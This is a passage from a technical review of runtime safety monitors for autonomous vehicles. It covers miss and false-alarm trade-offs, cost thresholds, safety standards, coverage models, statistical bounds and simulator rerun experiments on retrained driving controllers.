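Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would lower the break-even ratio only from 1,010 to 1,000, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would lower it to 101.

At ten decisions per second, 100,000 decisions take 2.8 hours, and this monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. False alarms on neighbouring frames often belong to the same event, so the car would stop less often than that, but passengers would still find it unusable. Hazards may also be much rarer than this. If one occurs every 10,000 kilometres, a car travelling at 50 km/h meets one in every 7.2 million decisions. Even on simulated robots, which fail far more often, *RESCUE* puts the break-even false-alarm rate at only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

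Test sets usually contain far more hazards than ordinary driving does, which makes monitors look better than they would on the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. On 100 plans, nine of them unsafe, some versions flagged five or six of the unsafe plans and raised 28 to 44 false alarms, or about five to nine for each unsafe plan caught. If only one plan in 100,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 46,000 to 87,000 false alarms for each unsafe plan caught.

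Prevalence also affects what a monitor's score means. Suppose engineers train a monitor on equal numbers of hazards and safe situations, and it gives a new situation a 90 per cent chance of being a hazard, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true prevalence is one in 100,000, the odds fall to 9 in 99,999, a probability of about 1 in 11,000. With a miss costing 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should not raise an alarm unless its score is at least about 99 per cent. Elkan proved the general form of this correction, which assumes that only the proportion of hazards has changed and that hazards look the same on the road as in training.

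Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that costs and prevalence are interchangeable, so doubling the prevalence has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false alarm. An operator who moves a fleet from city streets to a motorway where hazards are a tenth as common therefore needs to reset the threshold, even if the costs stay the same. They also note that the rule needs accurate probabilities. If the scores rank situations correctly but are not accurate probabilities, engineers can still find the lowest-cost threshold by trying several on labelled data.

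### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Engineers may not agree on a single exchange rate between crashes and lost trips. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore keep the two apart. They give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, which measures useful operation, and average three differences over the test cases:

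- **Safety gain** is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. A false alarm can reduce safety gain as well as availability, because the safety score depends on what happens to the vehicle, not on whether the alarm was correct.

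Suppose a controller on its own would crash in 20 of 1,000 trips. Each trip scores 1 for safety if there is no crash and 1 for the mission if the car reaches its destination. Every alarm ends the trip, and one false alarm in 30 causes a crash because another car hits the stopped vehicle from behind. Perfect perception would prevent all the crashes.

| | No monitor | Less sensitive monitor | More sensitive monitor |
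|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 0 | 15 | 18 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| Crashes caused by false alarms | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Crashes in total | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| Coverage | – | 75% | 90% |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Residual hazard | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The more sensitive monitor has better coverage but leaves more crashes, because coverage counts only the accidents that the controller would have caused alone.

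Guerin and colleagues tried their measures on a simulated car that used a network to detect pedestrians. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the experimenters corrupted the camera image with smoke, glare, rain and other disturbances.

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
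|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the network | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor seemed to detect the network's errors well, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 per cent. Much of that loss came from the scoring, which ended a run at the first alarm and counted every later frame as lost. Only about eight runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and the simulated car stopped instantly, which overstates the safety gain.

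*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same measures to monitors for a detector that sometimes overlooks a stopped car. A neural-network monitor had a safety gain of 0.0048 and an availability cost of 0.77, or about 160 false alarms for each dangerous error caught. A monitor based on fuzzy rules had an availability cost of only 0.03, but a safety gain of zero. The neural network is worth having only if a miss is at least 160 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures come from about a dozen dangerous errors in some 2,300 images. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for both monitors, but the totals are 0.0057 and 0.0050, so the comparison is rough.

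### How much worse is a miss?

The argument for treating a miss as far worse than a false alarm is that its harm can be irreversible. A car that stops unnecessarily can start again a few seconds later, but nobody can undo a fatal crash. Ling and Sheng give the similar examples of a missed cancer and a missed bomb at an airport. The monitor may also be the last defence. A driver who is watching the road has a chance to brake after the monitor misses a hazard, but in a driverless car with a doer/checker design, nothing else can intervene once the checker has let a dangerous command through. On this view, engineers should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, and the cost rule supports this as long as a false alarm does little harm.

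The opposing view is that false alarms can also hurt people. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe a car that brakes suddenly in ordinary traffic because its monitor has wrongly rejected a safe path. The driver behind does not expect this and hits the car, and that crash is as irreversible as any other.

The cost ratio has a limit because a false alarm can itself cause a crash. Let q be the probability that a false alarm causes a crash as serious as the one that a correct alarm prevents. A false alarm then costs at least q × C_miss, so a miss can cost at most 1 ÷ q times as much as a false alarm, however highly society values a life. The monitor with 1,010 false alarms per hazard caught would cause more serious crashes than it prevented if q were above about 0.1 per cent. The disagreement is therefore partly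 about q, which researchers can measure and which depends on the traffic. It should be close to zero for a delivery robot on an empty pavement and much higher for a car that brakes hard on a busy motorway.

A false alarm can endanger people even when no traffic is behind the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network proposes landing zones, and a monitor rejects those that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured by how many unsafe zones it caught, but 0.108 when measured by the zone where the drone would finally land, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good zone when no other safe one existed. For some images, the second figure was negative.

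False alarms can also reduce trust in the monitor. Drivers who have felt the car brake for no reason several times may override the next alarm, and operators may switch the monitor off. Crash investigators have examined collisions that happened after alarms had been suppressed. If drivers switch off a monitor with 90 per cent coverage on a third of trips, it prevents 60 per cent of accidents, fewer than a monitor with 75 per cent coverage that they leave on.

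The conflict between misses and false alarms is harder to avoid when alarms must come early. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a monitor that looked one step ahead wrongly rejected 1 per cent of safe behaviour, and looking six steps ahead raised this to 11 per cent. The researchers preferred four steps, with 8 per cent, because the monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead.

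How heavily to weigh a miss against a false alarm depends on the vehicle. A miss should count for much more where stopping is safe and nobody else can intervene, but the argument for this is much weaker where the fallback is itself dangerous.

### Planning inside the monitor's free space

Designers can avoid some false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. Mehmed and colleagues start from a commander/monitor design, another name for doer/checker. The monitor maps the free space around the car and blocks any planned path that leaves it. Because the monitor is simpler than the commander, its map is less precise. The monitor may map a lorry as wider than it is and reject a path that would have passed the lorry safely.

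In their solution, the monitor sends its map to the commander, which then plans only within the area both maps show as free. This is safe even if the monitor's map is wrong, because it can only remove free space from the commander's own map.

They proved in an abstract model that a working monitor in this design never blocks a working commander. The proof uses k-induction, which shows that the property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. It assumes that only one component fails at a time and that two working components always leave room for a path. In dense traffic, two cautious maps might leave no path. The proof also counts a phantom obstacle as a monitor fault, so it doesn't rule out a stop for an object that isn't there.

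The design gives up some comfort in return. In one example, the merged map shows three lanes as occupied, so the car has to move to the fourth. The method removes false alarms caused by differences in precision, which addresses much of the complaint about false alarms. It does not address misses, which the authors leave to diverse components and certification. If both maps omit the lorry, the commander can plan a path through it and the monitor will approve that path.

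### Why testing reveals more false alarms than misses

Test drivers notice a false alarm at once because the car brakes or swerves for no reason. A miss often has no visible effect, because the pedestrian steps back, the other driver gives way or the safety driver is already braking. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about object detectors. Each test car has several cameras that record tens of images per second, and nobody knows which objects the detector missed until people label the images.

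Unnoticed misses can push engineers towards the wrong threshold. Suppose a test programme produces 100 false alarms and 10 misses, and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The misses then cost 500 units and the false alarms 100, so it makes sense to try a lower threshold. But if the team notices every false alarm and only one miss, it will record 50 units for misses and 100 for false alarms. The team will probably raise the threshold, and its next set of records will seem to confirm that this was an improvement.

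Some methods build in this bias by tuning only on safe runs. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a system will stay safe. The researchers tested different thresholds on runs without violations and recommended 0.3, which gave no false alarms. At that threshold, the monitor intervenes only when the estimated probability of a violation exceeds 70 per cent. If the estimates are accurate, this threshold would satisfy the cost rule only if a false alarm cost more than twice as much as a miss. Safe runs can't reveal the problem because they contain no violations for the monitor to miss.

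Filters that suppress brief false alarms create a similar risk. One monitor in *AutoAgent0* intervened only after its uncertainty warning had lasted three consecutive updates. With a pedestrian in the lane, the warning never lasted that long, and the car hit the pedestrian.

Ramanagopal and colleagues propose a way to find misses without labels. Their software flags a possible miss when the detector loses a car that the software can still track from frame to frame, or finds a car in only one of a stereo camera's two images. A classifier then removes the less plausible cases. On recordings from real roads, the best version had an average precision of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.87 when the software flagged every inconsistency. But the software can't flag a car that the detector misses in every frame and in both images, because that produces no inconsistency.

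### What the standards require

The four main standards require developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but none sets a universal maximum for misses or false alarms. They differ in which errors they cover.

ISO 26262, the standard for faults, covers both a broken sensor that stops the monitor from raising an alarm and a software fault that triggers hard braking. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by the severity of the harm (S0 to S3), how often people are exposed to it (E0 to E4) and whether someone can control it (C0 to C3), using the classes listed by Czarnecki and Kuwajima. A false alarm that causes hard braking on a motorway can therefore be rated more serious than a miss at walking speed.

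ISO 21448 covers errors that occur when everything works as designed, which includes most of the misses and false alarms discussed here. Under the current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), developers specify acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), these criteria can be qualitative or quantitative, and developers then break them down into targets for particular kinds of scenario. The standard's forerunner (ISO, 2019) suggested a long test drive with a separate maximum for each type of failure, such as false positives and false negatives.

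Developers can turn a quantitative criterion into a limit on misses. If they accept one crash per 10 million kilometres and the controller meets a hazard every 10,000 kilometres, the monitor and its fallback can fail in at most one of every 1,000 hazards.

The standard's worked example for emergency braking concerns false alarms. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that ISO 21448 treats unintended braking as hazardous because it can cause rear-end collisions and make occupants fall. An annex to the standard proposes that such braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers:

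average distance between collisions = total distance driven ÷ number of rear-end collisions

In a country where cars travel 1 trillion kilometres a year and have 500,000 rear-end collisions, the limit would be one unintended braking every 2 million kilometres. At 50 km/h and ten decisions per second, that is about one in 1.4 billion decisions. A monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate might satisfy the cost rule if misses were expensive enough, but it would far exceed this limit.

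Betschinske and colleagues call the benchmark conservative because not every unintended braking leads to a collision. The benchmark also suits a car with a human driver. If emergency braking fails to act, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, whereas unintended braking creates a new danger. A driverless car that depends on its monitor needs an equally explicit limit on misses.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends this work to AI in road vehicles. The specification provides a framework for deriving safety requirements, with sections on classifying errors by their effect on safety and on designing metrics and thresholds. This allows developers to treat missing a pedestrian in the road differently from missing one on the far pavement.

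UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, supported by evidence that includes operational data. Developers can't meet that requirement by reporting a low miss rate if the monitor's unnecessary stops endanger other road users.

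## Probability models and proofs about miss rates

Engineers often predict a vehicle's accident rate by multiplying the controller's hazard rate by one minus the monitor's coverage. If both figures come from the same vehicle in the same conditions, the result is correct by definition. Terrosi and colleagues warned that it can be wrong if engineers reuse an old coverage figure for a retrained controller. It can also be wrong if they reuse the figure for a new route.

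### Why coverage changes with the controller

Suppose a monitor prevents 99 per cent of crashes into stopped vehicles but only 50 per cent of crashes with vehicles that cut in. The developers retrain the controller, which becomes much better with stopped vehicles and slightly worse with vehicles that cut in. The hazards and accidents per million kilometres are:

| | Coverage | Hazards before | Accidents before | Hazards after | Accidents after |
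|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 99% | 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 14 | 7.0 |
| Total | – | 100 | 5.9 | 24 | 7.1 |

Retraining removes about three-quarters of the hazards, but accidents rise by a fifth because the monitor's coverage falls from 94 to 70 per cent. Coverage is an average over the hazards, and retraining changes their mix. An engineer who reused the old coverage figure would predict 1.4 accidents per million kilometres, a fifth of the true number.

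In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) showed that, for any program paired with a checker, coverage has a definite value only for a given program and the situations it will face. Changing either can in principle move coverage anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. A better program is certain to make the whole system safer only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this, and Terrosi and colleagues later saw coverage fall in a simulated car.

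A related mistake is to average coverage over driving conditions according to the amount of driving in each. Suppose a car meets 900,000 situations on dry roads, where the controller creates 90 hazards and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them. It meets another 100,000 in rain, where the controller creates 500 hazards and the monitor catches 60 per cent. Weighting coverage by the number of situations gives 91.5 per cent, which implies about 50 misses. The monitor actually misses about 205 hazards, because most of them occur in the rain, and its coverage of all hazards is only 65 per cent.

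Popov and Strigini express the difference as a covariance:

probability of an undetected failure = F × (1 − C) − cov(failure, coverage)

Here F is the controller's average probability of failure and C is the coverage averaged over situations. If the monitor does worse in situations where the controller fails more often, as in the rain example, the covariance is negative and the number of misses rises. Engineers rarely know the sign of the covariance, so the formula without that term gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on misses.

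The same problem affects tests where researchers insert faults to see how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept such tests for hardware faults caused by cosmic rays, because a laboratory can use stronger radiation of the same type to produce the same mix of faults faster. They see no comparable argument for design faults, since the inserted faults may have little in common with the real ones. By the same reasoning, coverage measured on artificially blurred camera images may not hold for the errors a network makes on clear ones.

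### One miss probability for every hazard

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, built a model that uses a single miss probability. They estimated how often hazards occur from drone recordings of German motorways, counting as a hazard any moment when two vehicles could collide within five seconds under pessimistic assumptions. By that broad definition, a car driving at 100 to 130 km/h meets a hazard about every 18 seconds, or 1.8 million times in 9,100 hours.

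If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, its probability of an accident in those 9,100 hours is nearly 2 per cent. If it also crashes in one of every million hazards that it detects correctly, the probability exceeds 80 per cent. The increase is large because the car detects nearly all of the 1.8 million hazards. It overlooks only about 180, and in the model each of these has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a crash. A low miss rate is therefore of little use if the response to detected hazards is even slightly unreliable, although the comparison depends on the assumed crash probabilities.

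The researchers also found that it hardly mattered whether the car overlooked a hazard for 0.8 or 3.2 seconds. Their model gives a late detection the same chance of ending in a crash however late it is, so this result is not evidence that delay is harmless. They acknowledged that overlooked hazards may differ in kind from easily detected ones, but did not explore that possibility.

### A monitor that may be perfect

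Another approach estimates the probability that the monitor has no faults, which avoids the need to estimate coverage. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed it in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* for systems with a complex channel and a simple one, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their example is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

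For two ordinary channels, multiplying the failure probabilities is unsafe because a situation that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication is valid if the figure for the simple channel is the probability that it is imperfect:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel has any fault that could ever make it fail. The proof has three steps:

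1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. The simple channel is either perfect or not before the demand arrives. A failure of the complex channel on one demand therefore carries no information about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

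If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels, which gives roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. This value doubles the total in the example, and improving the channels cannot bring it below one in 100,000.

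This argument is attractive for a learned controller because p_B does not depend on the mix of hazards, so retraining changes only p_A. But a perfect monitor must handle every hazard the safety claim covers. A monitor with a known specification gap is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the controller's own failure rate. Engineers can narrow the claim, for example to collisions with stationary obstacles directly ahead, but they then need a separate argument for the remaining hazards.

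### Common causes in four designs for a highway pilot

Even a small blind spot shared by a controller and its monitor can cause more undetected errors than all the monitor's independent misses. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 situations, and the monitor independently misses 1 per cent of those errors. One situation in a million then contains an undetected error. If a tenth of the controller's errors instead come from a shared blind spot, the monitor misses all of those, and the total rises to about 11 in a million. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, by Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes and found no preferred way to protect against such failures in software.

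Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, modelled shared failures in four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision:

- **Triple modular redundancy:** three complete driving systems vote on what to do.
- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback:** one monitor checks both the main driving system and a fallback system.
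- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback:** the main system and the fallback each have their own monitor.
- **AD-EYE:** a monitor sets limits for the main system, and a fallback takes over if the main system breaks them. Nothing checks the fallback.

Each complex component fails on average once in 100,000 hours. In the baseline, 30 per cent of these failures produce wrong output and the rest produce no output. A monitor that produces wrong output may approve an unsafe path, which is a miss, or reject a safe one.

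Over 35,000 hours of operation, the layer-wise design was the most likely to avoid a dangerous failure. When the researchers ran the model until every car had either stopped safely or failed dangerously, AD-EYE had the highest share of safe endings, followed by the channel-wise design. The layer-wise design can keep driving after some failures, which improves availability but leaves the car exposed to the next failure. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design stop sooner, so their results depended more on whether the last-resort emergency stop worked.

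The researchers then varied the share of common-cause failures between 5 and 20 per cent. A larger share lengthened the average time before a car stopped or failed, because one shared failure replaces several separate ones. With three components, raising the share from 5 to 20 per cent cuts the rate of failure events from 2.9 to 2.6 per 100,000 hours. The larger share did not change how the designs ranked on average time, and it barely altered the long-run split between safe and dangerous endings.

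In the model, components break down at random times, whatever the traffic is doing. The model does not include cases where a working controller and a working monitor both overlook the same hazard, such as a white lorry in low sun, so these results do not show that a shared blind spot is harmless. The failure rates are estimates agreed with an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues did not check the results against real vehicles.

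### A calibrated bound on misses

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that ranks a new score against scores from past examples to guarantee a limit on the error rate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies it to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the researchers define a perception fault as an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. A run counts as a miss if the monitor has raised no alarm by the time the first fault occurs.

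The monitor scores how unusual each image is. In a set of calibration runs, the researchers record the score at the first fault of each run. In operation, the monitor stays silent only if the current score is lower than nearly all of those recorded scores. The probability of a miss, given that a fault occurs, then has this limit:

miss probability ≤ δ + 1 ÷ (n + 1) + D

Engineers set the level δ themselves. If δ is 5 per cent and there are 99 calibration faults, the monitor raises an alarm whenever at least five of the 99 recorded scores are lower than the current one. A smaller δ means fewer misses but more false alarms.

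The correction for a finite calibration set is 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n counts only the calibration runs that contained a fault. With 99 faults the correction is 1 per cent, and with 19 it is 5 per cent. To guarantee a total miss rate of 0.1 per cent, engineers need at least 1,000 runs with faults, since with fewer the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the neural network.

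**D** is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration faults and real faults, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If 10 per cent of real faults are of a kind that never occurs in calibration, D is at least 0.1. With δ at 5 per cent and 99 calibration faults, the limit on misses then rises from 6 per cent to at least 16 per cent.

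Nobody knows D in practice, because calculating it requires the distribution of faults that the vehicle has yet to meet. Sinha and colleagues note that no tight limit on D is possible without further assumptions. They prove that D is zero if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same control method, with a supervisor that knows the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. A new airport, unfamiliar weather or a retrained network can break these assumptions. More calibration data from the old conditions reduces the correction for sample size but does not reduce D.

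The guarantee also covers the fallback. The controller makes only moves from which the vehicle can still reach safety without its camera, so the same three terms limit the probability of breaking any safety constraint. In a simulation of a drone crossing a road, the controller slowed down until it had a plan for landing on the far side. When another version looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road.

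For the aircraft, the researchers used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs. They had trained the network on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the runs also included rain, snow and darkness. The miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, with almost no false alarms at limits down to 5 per cent. At a limit of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have left it. The test runs came from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs, which made D zero by design. The experiment therefore supports the other two terms but does not show how the monitor performs on new kinds of fault.

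### When two situations look the same

Some misses are unavoidable however well engineers calibrate the monitor. Suppose low sun turns the camera image completely white, whether or not there is a lorry ahead. A monitor that relies on this image has to respond the same way in both cases. If it brakes for 20 per cent of white images, it misses 80 per cent of the lorries and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the empty roads. The two error rates add up to 100 per cent whatever the braking rate.

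Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend this to situations that look similar but not identical:

m + f + s ≥ 1

Here m is the probability that the monitor allows an action when it is dangerous, f is the probability that it blocks the action when it is safe, and s is the total variation distance between the sensor readings in the two situations. The monitor allows the action with probability 1 − f in the safe situation and m in the dangerous one. Since its decision depends only on the readings, these probabilities can differ by at most s, so m is at least 1 − f − s. If s is 0.3 and engineers accept false alarms in 10 per cent of safe situations, the monitor must miss at least 60 per cent of the dangerous ones.

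Engineers can change s by improving the sensor but not by improving the algorithm. More readings help if they differ at least slightly between the two situations, but not if they are identical. The car can still be safe without telling the situations apart. Engineers can keep it off roads where the hazard occurs, or it can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down early. If no such action exists, it can switch to the fallback.

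Wan and colleagues also show how a controller can defeat a monitor by trying repeatedly. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe plans, and the controller keeps submitting unsafe plans until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that one passes is 40 per cent within 10 plans and 92 per cent within 50. They propose that the monitor compute in advance a set of actions that are safe in every situation consistent with the readings, and that the controller choose only from that set.

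The resulting limit on unsafe actions holds for any controller, including a retrained one. A poor controller triggers the fallback more often but does not weaken the guarantee. But the limit holds only if the estimate of the vehicle's state is valid whichever controller is driving, and calibration on one controller's runs does not show that it is.

### Guarantees on false alarms

Guaranteeing a low rate of false alarms is easier than guaranteeing a low rate of misses, because engineers need a model only of normal operation. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for systems whose safety proof uses a supermartingale certificate. The certificate assigns a number to each state, and the proof requires that number to fall on average at every step. For a robot climbing a hill, the number can be the distance to the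 target. The proof no longer applies if the real hill is more slippery than the one in the model.

The monitor tests this by betting. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it at each step on the number falling by less than the proof requires. While the proof's condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 units, Ville's inequality therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 1 per cent, however long the robot runs.

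There is no matching guarantee that the monitor will detect a violation, because small violations can be very slow to show up. The hill robot's model, for example, allows it to slip on a quarter of its steps. Suppose the monitor always stakes half its wealth, so that a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The monitor typically needs about 50 steps to reach 100 units if the robot slips on half its steps, but about 2,200 if it slips on 30 per cent. Giacobbe and colleagues, who tested detection only by experiment, use strategies that adapt the stake, but a small enough violation can still take arbitrarily long to detect. To guarantee detection by a deadline, engineers would have to specify the smallest violation the monitor must detect.

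### Proofs that a monitor misses no alarm

Engineers can prove that a monitor misses nothing if they have a complete probability model of both normal and dangerous behaviour. Van der Maas and Junges (2025) construct such monitors automatically in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with known probabilities, while an observer sees only sensor readings. In their example, a car is on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road, and its sensor reads "icy" both when the car is on the icy road and when it is off the road.

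In one example, a monitor uses dry or icy readings to judge whether a car is off the road, with an alarm threshold of 25 per cent. After the readings dry, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 10 per cent. After dry, icy, icy, it is 13/22, or 59 per cent. A monitor that waits for two consecutive icy readings before raising the alarm is correct for every possible sequence of up to three readings. The method for verifying monitors searches for a sequence on which the monitor gives the wrong answer, corrects the monitor, and repeats until no such sequence remains. The verification problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, but the researchers' software has verified monitors on as many as 10²² sequences.

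The proof covers a fixed number of readings and assumes an exactly known model, which engineers rarely have for a car in traffic. It also defines a missed alarm by the estimated risk, not by whether the car has left the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the monitor correctly stays silent because the risk is below the threshold, although the car has already left the road in one case in ten. After "dry, icy, icy", it correctly raises an alarm, although the car is still on the road in 41 per cent of cases. A monitor with no missed alarms in this sense can therefore still miss hazards, because the sensor cannot distinguish an icy road from no road.

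## Experiments that rerun the same episode with and without intervention

A proof can show that a monitor follows its rule, but only an experiment can show whether intervening would have changed the outcome. An ordinary test cannot settle this, because it shows only one of the two outcomes. In a simulator, researchers can return the car and everything around it to the same state and run the episode again without the intervention. Each pair of runs has one of four results:

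| | Crash with the monitor | Safe with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash without the monitor** | Crash not prevented | Rescue |
| **Safe without the monitor** | Harm | No change |

This table sorts episodes by what happened to the vehicle, regardless of whether there was an alarm. A false alarm that only delays the car counts as "no change", while one that leads to a rear-end collision counts as harm. The rerun must reproduce the original conditions, because if a pedestrian walks differently the second time, a different result may not be due to the monitor.

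### Five stages of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues used reruns to test whether a monitor keeps its coverage when developers retrain the controller. In theory, coverage can change because it is an average over the hazards that a particular controller creates. They trained one neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor, which was the same for all five, used LiDAR and no machine learning. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate the relative speed of objects ahead, and signaled for braking when the car came too close to stop in time.

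Each controller faced 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Every scenario went through the same procedure:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the researchers recorded the starting conditions and every command.
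2. They replayed the same commands with the monitor running. They logged its alarms but did not let it brake.
3. If the original run had ended in a crash, they enabled the brakes for the last two seconds before impact.
4. If the car avoided the crash, they ended the run and counted a success for the monitor.

The experimenters withheld braking until the end because slowing the car for an early false alarm might have prevented it from encountering the hazard that caused the original crash.

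The most striking comparison is between C2 and C5, the two best controllers:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
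| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

Without the monitor, C5 had 42 per cent fewer crashes per kilometre than C2 in default traffic. With the monitor, it crashed more often than C2 at every traffic level. That gap was widest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 had 18 per cent more crashes than C2 with the monitor and 26 per cent fewer without it.

Using coverage measured on C2 to predict the crash rate for C5 gives 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The rate in the replays was 0.174, so the prediction is 39 per cent too low.

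Further training did not usually have this effect. From C1 to C5, the monitored car became safer at every traffic level, and in default traffic its crash rate fell from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre. The published figures allow 40 comparisons between two stages at the same traffic level. In six of them, the controller that was safer without the monitor was more dangerous with it, and four of those six are the comparisons between C2 and C5.

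Terrosi and colleagues suggest that C5 had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor could not handle. This explanation fits the figures, but the figures are not broken down by crash type, so the experiment does not show which hazards the monitor was missing.

### How firm the result is

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the design allows a rough check. Each run ends at the first crash, so a controller can have at most 600 crashes at each traffic level. If each controller had only 100, the fall in coverage from 76 to 57 per cent would still be nearly three standard errors from zero, and so unlikely to be due to chance.

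The evidence that the better controller raised this car's crash rate is weaker than the evidence that coverage changes with the controller. Even if all 600 runs had ended in a crash, the 18 per cent increase would be only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Pooling the four traffic levels gives an average increase of 13 per cent, about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, but this treats the levels as independent even though the car drove the same routes in all of them.

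An earlier version of the experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. At a workshop in February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues presented preliminary results in which the monitor prevented 82 per cent of crashes with C2 and 74 per cent with C5. The fall of 8 percentage points compares with 14 to 19 in the later paper. Coverage with C1 was 75 per cent, almost the same as with C5.

Those preliminary results also show why a monitor can seem to get worse when only the controller has changed. Between C1 and C2, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 63 to 14 per cent, although the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.29 per cent and coverage rose. The share fell because hazards were rarer with the safer controller.

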